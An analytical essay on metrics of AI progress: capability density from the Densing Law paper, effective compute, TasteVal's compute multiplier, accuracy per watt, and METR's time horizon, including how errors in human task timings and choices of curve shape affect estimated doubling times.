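Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, borrow parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets inside a model. They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂(S) / N,

the number of parameters a reference model would need to reach the same score, divided by the number the model has. A model with 4 billion parameters and a density of 3 scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion.

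Small reference models score near chance on most tests, so the curve from parameters to score has two parts. The first uses loss, a measure of prediction error that improves steadily even in small models. Xiao and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters and fitted

L = a·N^(−α) + b·D^(−β),

where L is the loss on the test answers, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. The second part is an S-shaped curve from loss to score, which they fitted to larger, well-trained models. To find an effective parameter count, they run the calculation backwards, from score to loss and from loss to parameters, with D fixed at one trillion tokens.

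They calculated density for 29 open models released from February 2023 onwards, using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The natural logarithm of the highest density so far rose by about 0.0073 a day, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 / 0.0073, or about 95 days. The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

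With 35% of the parameters, MiniCPM-2.4B, released in February 2024, roughly matched the score of Mistral-7B, released 127 days earlier. Equal scores mean equal effective parameter counts, so the ratio of the two densities is 1/0.35, or about 2.9, which gives a doubling time of 84 days. The effective parameter count cancels here, so any reference curve would give the same answer. Comparisons between models with different scores do depend on the curve, and the trend line relies on many of them.

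Density also differs from capability by design. Llama-3.1-405B was among the strongest open models that Xiao and colleagues tested, but it was not the densest, because it needed so many parameters to reach that level of capability.

### Flat curves and extrapolation

Where the reference curve is flat, a small difference in score becomes a large difference in equivalent input. If p is a score's position between the bottom of the S-curve (0) and the top (1), an error in the score shifts the estimated loss in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at the midpoint, 21 at 0.95 and 51 at 0.98. A one-point error therefore shifts the estimated loss about five times as much at 0.95 as at the midpoint. A model at the very top has no effective parameter count, and neither does one whose estimated loss is below b·D^(−β), since no number of parameters would bring the reference model's loss that low.

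The flat bottom also weakens the paper's finding that density grew 50% faster after ChatGPT's release. Xiao and colleagues note that most open models from before February 2023 could not achieve meaningful scores on their benchmarks. The earlier growth rate is therefore based on scores that give little information about effective size.

Estimating high densities requires extrapolating the loss formula. Gemma-2-9B has a density of about 3, so its effective size is about 27 billion parameters, more than 30 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula. One trillion tokens is also about 20 times the most data used to train any of those models. Xiao and colleagues checked that their S-curve predicted the scores of larger models from their losses, but this tests only the step from loss to score, not the loss formula.

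An extrapolated parameter count can depend heavily on how a test is scored and which questions it includes. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li fitted a straight line between models' scores on 1,400 factual questions and the logarithm of their parameter counts. The largest model in the fit had 1.6 trillion parameters, and extending the line gave an estimate of 9.7 trillion for GPT-5.5. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that it raised negative scores to zero within each difficulty level, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They do not trust that figure either, and consider the difference between the two estimates evidence against the method as Li applied it.

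Li's data also show that the doubling time depends on the test. If density doubled every 3.5 months on these questions, models of a given size should have gained about 15 percentage points a year. Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was under 2 points and indistinguishable from zero. Benjamin and Lawrence got the same result in every variation they tried. They add that models of a given size did improve on tests of general knowledge and programming, so Li's finding limits where the densing law applies but doesn't refute it. Storing more obscure facts may require more parameters, while better training can improve reasoning without making the model larger.

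### Effective compute

Effective compute applies the same idea to training. Epoch AI defines it as the compute used multiplied by the efficiency gain over a reference method. Suppose a new method reaches every score with a tenth of the operations an older one needs. A model trained with the new method using 10²⁴ operations then has an effective compute of 10²⁵ operations, because the older method would have needed that many to match it.

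The single factor of ten applies only if the saving is the same at every scale. For image classification, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that estimates of progress can vary about tenfold between easy and difficult thresholds.

When an efficiency gain grows with scale, the choice of reference design can determine whether the measured gain grows over time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute but the same method. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Their efficiency gain over the older LSTM design grows by about 63% a year, doubling every 17 months, while their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two and so has no doubling time. The gain over the LSTM grows because the LSTM becomes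 relatively less efficient as compute increases.

Multiplying separate gains also does not reliably give their combined gain. In the same study's experiments, the individual improvements over the LSTM implied a combined gain of 21.7-fold, but a model with all of them gained only 7.9-fold.

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but acknowledges these limits. It also notes that the concept ignores the difference between serial and parallel computation. Twice as many chips can do twice as many calculations at once, but they cannot always finish a sequence of dependent steps in half the time.

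### Experimental compute in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses hours on a chip to measure how well a model chooses experiments and interprets their results. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, such as selecting data for training a language model. The model under test describes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every participant, runs it on one Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on the chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, also attempted the tasks with the same coding agent and time limit. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline.

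For a single attempt, the score is

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours,

with both counted at the lower of the two final scores. The stronger side's hours run until it first reaches that score, and the weaker side's hours are its whole budget. If the expert finishes 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. An expert who stopped improving after ten hours still counts as having used 40.

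The overall figure is a geometric mean over attempts and then tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5 it is 2.30, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The comparison with people is partly indirect. The expert baseline cannot distinguish between models far above or below it, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare recent models with Claude Opus 5.0 and old ones with GPT-4, then convert the results into expert units. The conversion assumes that the ratio between two references is the same at every score.

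Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before. The median estimate stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months when every model was compared directly with the experts, or when different models were used to link the references. The recent doubling time is therefore fairly insensitive to the choice of reference within this set of tasks, but the set has only eight tasks, and the multipliers on them often differ by orders of magnitude.

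Jaffe and Sherburn also report a performance multiplier, which rates the same attempts by their final scores, with a deliberately weak solution set at 0 and the expert's final result at 1. This multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months, with no significant change of pace. From Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, it rose by 13%, from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose 2.7-fold, from 0.84 to 2.30. One likely reason for the difference is that scores improve slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better researcher can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner.

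The doubling time for hours is more meaningful than the one for the performance multiplier, because hours have a true zero, while the multiplier's zero is set by a chosen weak solution. Between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, the average multiplier rose from 0.22 to 1.14, or 2.4 doublings. If we treat these averages as results on a single task and move the zero down by the distance between the weak solution and the expert, the same results become 0.61 and 1.07, or 0.8 doublings.

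The compute multiplier has a sound unit, but it leaves out other inputs. The 40-hour limit does not include the computation a model uses to think, so part of a higher multiplier can come from using more of that computation. Opus 5.0, for example, improved from 0.58 at low reasoning effort to 1.29 at the maximum. Comparing costs in dollars would favour the models much more strongly, since an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average and an expert's cost $9,123.

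The tasks also give unusually clear feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell to 49% and 40% of their usual values, though neither drop was statistically significant. If hiding the scoring method reduced every model's multiplier by a similar proportion, the doubling time would not change, but two models are too few to establish this pattern.

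### Accuracy divided by power

Dividing a score by a physical quantity does not give the score a unit, although it may resemble converting the score to an equivalent number of parameters or amount of compute. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) divides a model's average accuracy by the average power its chip draws. It compares each year's best small model and local hardware on a mix of chat and reasoning questions.

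| Year | Success rate | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years, doubling about every ten months, because accuracy rose 3.1-fold and power fell 1.7-fold. Power has a true zero, but accuracy is a score capped at 100%, and replacing it with the odds of success would turn the 5.3-fold gain into a 14-fold gain. Accuracy can also rise by at most another factor of 1.4, so any later doubling would have to come mostly from lower power.

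Dividing accuracy by power also treats halving the power as equivalent to doubling the accuracy, a trade-off few users would accept. On questions with ten possible answers, a one-watt device that guessed at random would score 0.1 per watt, about 24 times the 2025 figure.

Power is the rate of energy use, so a chip that draws half the power but takes twice as long to give the same answer has twice the accuracy per watt, even though it uses the same energy per answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report accuracy per joule, which accounts for time, and find an 18-fold improvement because newer chips answer faster.

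### What twice the equivalent input buys

When a system's equivalent input doubles, it matches a reference system with twice the parameters or compute. The resulting performance gain depends on how the reference system's performance scales with that input, and the curve usually flattens. In the transformer experiments of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to compute to the power −0.093. Doubling compute thus removes about 6% of it, and halving it takes about 1,700 times as much compute. With the exponent of 0.154 that the study quotes from earlier work, halving it takes about 90 times as much. Neither calculation measures how much more useful the resulting model would be.

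An equivalence also holds only at the score where the two systems match. OpenAI's o1 has a compute multiplier of 0.07 in TasteVal, meaning the experts needed about 7% of o1's budget to match its final score. With 14 times its budget, o1 would not necessarily match the experts' final scores, and Jaffe and Sherburn report that older models often made little progress beyond their first solutions. Tadepalli raises a similar objection to economic models that add up researchers in units of efficiency. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

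## METR's time horizon as a count of human working minutes

METR's time horizon is a number of human working minutes, so its doubling time is meaningful if the recorded minutes are right. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave an updated doubling time of 3.6 months on 20 November 2026.

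### From timed people to a horizon

The first version of the measure used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

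To find out how long a task takes, METR hires skilled professionals, whom it calls baseliners, and times them. They have about five years of experience on average and generally work with the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, which means multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. Suppose three baseliners finish a task in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up after two hours. The product of the three successful times is 216,000 and its cube root is 60, so METR records the task's length as one hour.

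Each agent then attempts every task several times, because the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The 2025 paper used about eight runs per task. An automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. The last stage fits a logistic curve to the agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β · (ln h − ln t).

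Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The formula matches an item response model with ability ln h and difficulty ln t, except that the difficulty comes from timing people instead of from the agents' results.

Now suppose that an agent attempts four tasks ten times each:

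| Human time | Successes in ten runs | Fitted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 91% |
| 1 hour | 7 | 68% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 9% |

On the best-fitting curve, the odds of success fall by a factor of 2.1 whenever the human time doubles, and the chance of success crosses 50% at two hours. The agent's horizon is therefore two hours, although no task in the set takes that long. If the chance of success for a successor released a year later crosses 50% at eight hours, the horizon has doubled twice, or once every six months.

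The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The invented agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at 34-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is 3.6 times shorter than its 50% horizon. For the real models in the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. It doubled every 204 days, compared with 207 days for the 50% horizon. These similar doubling times are weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be, because both horizons are calculated from the same two fitted numbers for each model.

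According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent with a two-hour horizon gets consistent results on some two-hour tasks and mixed results on others. Its 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that it always succeeds on half of the tasks, or that it succeeds half the time on each. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

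METR (2026), a list of the time horizon's limitations by one of the measure's main designers, describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so an agent might take one hour to complete a task that takes a person eight. Running for thirty hours does not by itself give an agent a thirty-hour horizon. "Serial" excludes work that many people could share out, so METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

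### The pace up to early 2026

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The models they tested run from GPT-2, released in February 2019 with a horizon of two seconds, to o3, released in April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold rise, or 11.7 doublings in 74 months. These two end points give a doubling time of 6.3 months. The line fitted to all the leading models gives a doubling time of 207 days, or 6.8 months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

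The o3 model lay further above the trend line than chance would easily explain, which suggested that the pace had picked up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) estimated separate doubling times for 2024 and the first part of 2025.

| Models | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4× | Kwa and colleagues |
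| 2024 | 143 days | 5.9× | Kwa and colleagues |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9× | ryan_greenblatt |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5× | ryan_greenblatt |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (110 days) | 10× | Kinniment and colleagues |

The two estimates for 2024 differ by six weeks. Only a handful of models set records in a single year, so adding or removing one can change the slope considerably. Some press reports of the November 2026 update wrongly give the doubling time of METR's original chart as four months. The 2025 paper's figure was seven months, so these reports make the later speed-up look much smaller than it was.

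An individual horizon is far less certain than the long-run trend. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Most of this uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI. A set that happens to contain easy tasks raises the horizon of every model tested on it, but an error that changes every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the slope of the trend.

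A doubling time calculated from only two models, however, is nearly useless. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve, which implies a doubling every two months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even if we treat the five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 as exact, the doubling time could be anything from 20 days to 30 months. Errors shared by the two estimates make the true range narrower, but it is still wide.

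In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the record time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. The long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra allowed for a faster recent trend. By March, Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative.

### How the first suite ran out of long tasks

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger suite of 228 tasks, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1). The new suite narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, however, the interval was still wide. METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long. When METR added the model to its public chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements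 above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

In the invented example, if the first agent had succeeded eight times instead of seven on the one-hour task, its fitted horizon would have risen from 2 hours to 2 hours 19 minutes. Suppose a much stronger agent succeeds ten times on each of the two shorter tasks, nine times on the four-hour task and seven times on the 16-hour task. Its fitted horizon is 29 hours, and one more success on the 16-hour task raises it to 52 hours. The stronger agent's curve crosses 50% well beyond the longest task, so its horizon depends on the shape of the curve at lengths where there are no tasks to check it.

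Small decisions in the analysis also begin to matter. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. Correcting it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones. If horizons span a tenfold range, an error of that size at the top and none at the bottom would make the measured growth rate about 10% too high.

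Kinniment and colleagues measured newer models on the TH1.1 tasks and a new set, TH2. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and some that are more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If a working week means 40 hours, this matches the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast.

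If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, in about seven and a half months. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their own trend and estimated that the horizon would reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

The trend holds for tasks whose success a program can check. Some of the new tasks require judgment instead. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. The update's title says that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and its appendices cover difficulty estimates, the timing of people, diagnostics for the time horizon and a separate index called MCI. The human times for the new long tasks are partly estimated, so it is important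 to know how errors in them would affect the doubling time.

### Errors in the human times

If every recorded time is too long by the same factor, the doubling time does not change, just as it would not change with a different unit. The error does change the date at which the horizon reaches a given length. A tenfold error equals 3.3 doublings, which shifts every such date by 23 months at the older pace and by 12 months at the current one.

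Some choices in METR's method probably multiply all horizons by roughly the same factor. For example, using the ordinary average of successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise recorded times by about 25%. The choice of baseliner can matter much more. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming work both to contractors and to the people who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A horizon in maintainers' minutes would therefore be much shorter, and its doubling time would be the same only if the ratio between the two groups' times does not depend on task length.

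An error that grows with task length changes the doubling time. Suppose that in the invented example a recorded time of two hours is correct, but a recorded time of eight hours is twice the true value. The successor's true horizon is then four hours, so the horizon doubled only once in the year and the true doubling time is twelve months instead of six.

More generally, suppose that recorded horizons rise by a factor R over some period, and that the overestimate grows evenly by a factor B across that range on a logarithmic scale. The logarithm of the recorded horizon has risen by ln R, of which ln B is error. The true growth rate is therefore

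g_true = g_recorded · (1 − ln B / ln R).

If METR instead underestimates how much time long tasks take, the minus sign becomes a plus. The next table shows the results for a twofold bias and a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months.

| Range of task lengths | Error in growth rate | True doubling time if long tasks are overestimated | If underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 7.5% | 3.9 months | 3.3 months |
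| 16-fold | 25% | 4.8 months | 2.9 months |
| 4-fold | 50% | 7.2 months | 2.4 months |

METR's list of limitations relies on the first row. METR's tasks span roughly a 10,000-fold range of lengths, so even an error that varies with task length has little effect on the long-run doubling time. A doubling time measured over a recent period is more sensitive to such an error, because the record horizon rises only tenfold in a year at the current pace. A twofold bias over that range changes the growth rate by 30%.

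An error that grows evenly in this way is equivalent to raising every recorded time to a fixed power. As on a log-interval scale, this changes the doubling time but preserves comparisons of pace, so the speed-up from a doubling time of about seven months to one of 3.6 months would remain. A bias that affects only the longest tasks could create or hide a speed-up by itself.

Evidence about human times is most limited for long tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks across the whole suite lack valid timings. Tom Cunningham, a researcher at METR, has pointed out that a systematic error in the estimates for long tasks could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

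One of METR's own checks may contain an error of this type. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, using the benchmark's own estimates of human time, and found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The SWE-bench estimates assume an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues suggest that such estimates may understate how long a contractor would need, particularly on the easier tasks. This understatement would stretch the range of recorded task lengths. To explain the whole difference, the stretching would have to be severe enough to make a true fourfold rise in the horizon appear as a 16-fold rise.

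Leaving out failed attempts could instead make the human times too short, especially for long tasks, if many people failed because a task needed more time than they were willing to give it. In the 2025 paper, baseliners succeeded in 95% of their attempts on the tasks of 30 seconds or less, but in only 51% on the longer ones. METR replies that baseliners often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length.

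*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) tested several of these possibilities. METR's analysis treats each human time as exactly known. The reanalysis allowed for uncertainty from failed attempts and from tasks with only a few timings or only an estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two baseliners moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One would expect this pattern if most of the errors affect short and long tasks alike.

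Stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks, which is another bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical baseliner, and the true horizon has grown faster than the recorded one. For example, if baseliners at the top of a tenfold range of recorded task lengths were twice as fast as those at the bottom, a recorded doubling time of 3.6 months would mean a true one of 2.8 months. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

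### The success curve of a single agent

METR's formula also assumes that an agent's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve fitted to the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks. The curve is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so 2-minute tasks are about as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time.

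It is hard to locate the task length at which success crosses 50% when success hardly changes with length. The flexible curve substantially changed the horizons of models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, and moved some of those horizons outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian tested the new estimates by fitting each method to some families of tasks and using it to predict results on the others. The flexible curve did better than a straight-line fit on all twelve measures of accuracy, though the improvement came largely from the models in the 2-to-15-minute range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

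Repeated runs of a model on the same task carry less information than their number suggests. If the runs were independent and the straight-line fit were correct, about 60% of the sets of runs by one model on one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running an agent eight times on a task is therefore a poor substitute for having more tasks.

For the newest models, nobody knows how the curve continues. The relation between human time and AI difficulty was roughly straight up to about 30 hours, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must stay straight for longer tasks. If it is flat again between, say, 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement in the agents could raise horizons fivefold, but if it is steep, a large improvement could add few hours.

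### The shape of the trend

A doubling time describes the whole trend only if growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, propose a sigmoid instead, an S-shaped curve that rises ever faster at first and then levels off. They fitted

h(d) = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂)))

to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025, where d is the release date, γ is the ceiling and δ₁ and δ₂ are fitted constants. The inflection point, at which the curve stops getting steeper, fell on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential.

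That comparison favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They minimized squared errors in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same for a model with a two-hour horizon as for GPT-2, whose horizon is two seconds. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for every model. Each curve does best by the measure used to fit it, but Ge and colleagues' measure gives nearly all the weight to the few models with the longest horizons. The sigmoid also has one more free parameter.

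Later models provide a better test. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. The fitted curve's inflection point is in mid-2025, when record horizons were about two hours, so the curve should level off at roughly four hours. Opus 4.6 reached about twelve hours within months, and even the lower end of its interval is above five hours. A sigmoid's proportional growth also slows from the start, and by the inflection point its doubling time is twice the initial value. But METR's doubling times became shorter over this period.

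Ge and colleagues did not claim that a plateau was certain. They offered a second model that allows more growth, in which the horizon is the product of two sigmoids, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. They also proved that a product of many sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one, because each new technology takes over as the previous one levels off. On this view, past exponential growth came from a series of breakthroughs that may end.

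The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the basic model and June 2026 for reasoning. A doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 therefore counts against this version too. The general idea is harder to refute, since one can always explain continued growth by adding another sigmoid.

METR has publicly responded to such proposals that a logistic curve fits poorly as long as growth shows no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so when the data cover only that part, small changes in them produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a ceiling above the levels measured so far.

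Jonas Moss argued in 2026 that trajectories of several shapes fit METR's data. Three hypothetical futures show how this can happen. The next doubling takes 3.6 months in all of them, but each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in the first, the same time in the second, and 10% more in the third.

| Each later doubling takes | First two doublings | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
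| 10% less time | 6.8 months | 23 months |
| the same time | 7.2 months | 36 months |
| 10% more time | 7.6 months | 57 months |

The three futures reach their second doubling within a few weeks of each other, a gap METR could not detect with confidence intervals as wide as those for recent models. By the tenth doubling, when the horizon is about 1,000 times as long, the gap is almost three years. In the first future, the doubling times never add up to more than 36 months, so the horizon would become infinite by then.

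Kwa and colleagues compared some of these shapes. For models from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. This result covers only the past and doesn't rule out a gentler acceleration, which later measurements have shown. In its list of limitations, METR also grants that there is a good argument for faster-than-exponential growth eventually, because an AI able to do anything a person can would have no longest task. Forecasts depend heavily on how soon and how strongly that happens. METR notes that in the timelines model of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changing only how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

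## Whether twice the time horizon is twice the capability

Employers usually pay for labour by the hour, so two hours of work cost twice as much as one. Duration also has a true zero. If an agent's time horizon rises from one hour to two, the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing are worth twice as much in wages, so it seems natural to call the agent twice as capable.

Treating twice the time horizon as twice the capability assumes that capability is proportional to task length, but the measured horizons are also compatible with other relations. If capability grew with the square root of the horizon, doubling the horizon would mean about 41% more capability. If it grew with the logarithm, every doubling would add the same amount of capability, whether from one minute to two or from 20 hours to 40.

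### Human time and difficulty

In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued for measuring capability by the logarithm of the time horizon. He first notes that the share of METR's tasks that models complete has risen nearly linearly, with a steeper slope since about 2024, while the horizon has risen exponentially. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to an increase of about six percentage points in the share of tasks completed.

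The six points reflect the mix of task lengths in the suite. The tasks run from about one second to 30 hours, a range of nearly 17 doublings, and their lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each doubling therefore puts roughly one in 17 more tasks within reach. If the suite had a larger share of long tasks, the score would have risen faster in recent years. The score's linear rise is therefore weak evidence that capability itself rises linearly.

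Lewis's main argument is about people. He suggests that the time a person needs for a task follows, roughly,

time = 10^(difficulty − ability).

Under the formula, each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time a person needs for a task by ten, and each extra unit of ability divides it by ten. A doctoral student in mathematics might answer in an hour an exam question that would take an educated outsider weeks with the textbooks, but few people would conclude the student is hundreds of times as able. If the formula holds, an AI that masters one more unit of difficulty each year will have a time horizon that grows tenfold each year. The horizon would grow exponentially because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty, while the AI's ability would rise by the same amount each year.

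Research on response times gives this some support. When many people do the same task, such as a reaction test or an untimed online test, the logarithms of their times roughly follow a bell curve. In common statistical models of these times, a difference in ability changes the time on every item by the same factor, so one person might take half as long as another on each. METR's timings also differ by multiples, both between baseliners on the same task and between contractors and a codebase's maintainers.

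These findings are a good reason to compare human times by ratios, but they do not show that equal ratios are equal steps in difficulty. The logarithms of the times follow a bell curve whenever many separate causes each lengthen or shorten a time by some percentage, whatever the relation between time and difficulty. And if a model defines difficulty as the logarithm of time, then time grows exponentially with difficulty by definition. Checking whether the step in difficulty from one hour to ten is as large as the step from ten hours to a hundred requires a measure of difficulty that is not based on time.

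### If capability were proportional to minutes

Lewis also tries to show that the proportional reading has absurd results. In the figures he uses, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If capability is proportional to minutes, the 426-minute gain between them exceeds all earlier progress in AI, from the first programs to Opus 4.5. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Moving the zero of the scale or changing its unit would not avoid these results, because neither changes the ratio of one gain to another.

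The estimates for Opus 4.6 are uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% when the analysis leaves out publicly available tasks, while most other models' horizons hardly change. That would put its horizon at about 430 minutes and make the gain less than half of all earlier progress. Lewis notes that on the 80% horizon the gain is only 40% of all earlier progress.

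Better numbers would not remove the problem, however, because any quantity that doubles adds as much in that doubling as it had accumulated before. Transistor counts did this for decades, and nobody found it absurd, because they are only counts. The result for Opus 4.6 seems absurd only to someone who already has a rough idea of how much better it is than its predecessor. Lewis relies on that judgement, which is reasonable evidence against equating capability with minutes but weaker evidence for the logarithm in particular. If capability were proportional to the square root of the time horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be 57% as large as all previous progress, which some people might accept.

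One reply is that time really is the right unit for measuring capability, and that our impressions compress large differences, much as hearing compresses loudness. Lewis finds that this leads to odd conclusions about people, such as that a child who progresses from times tables to a doctorate has become many orders of magnitude better at mathematics. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* raises a related doubt about whether the exceptional productivity of Isaac Newton or James Watt had anything to do with the length of the tasks they could complete.

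The reply works better if it drops the claim about general capability and keeps only the one about wages. A buyer can reasonably care about the price of the largest self-contained software task that an agent completes in half of its attempts, and this price doubles with the horizon. But it is only loosely related to productivity. Lewis points out that while horizons rose from about one hour to five, METR's studies of software engineers using AI went from finding a slowdown of about 20% to finding a speed-up of about 20%, and the later figure came with many caveats.

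### Difficulty estimated from the AIs' own results

Nguyen and Fithian provide a measure of difficulty that does not come from a clock. They estimate how hard each of METR's tasks is for AI from which AIs succeed on it and how often, and then relate this difficulty to human time. For each pair of an AI and a task,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β·θ,

where p is the chance of success, α is the AI's ability, θ is the task's difficulty and β is a constant shared by all the AIs. The difficulty has three parts:

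θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect.

Here t is the human time, and f is a smooth curve that gives the average difficulty of tasks of that length. The family effect allows for groups of similar tasks that are all harder or easier than average for their length, and the task effect does the same for single tasks. METR's method amounts to assuming that f is a straight line.
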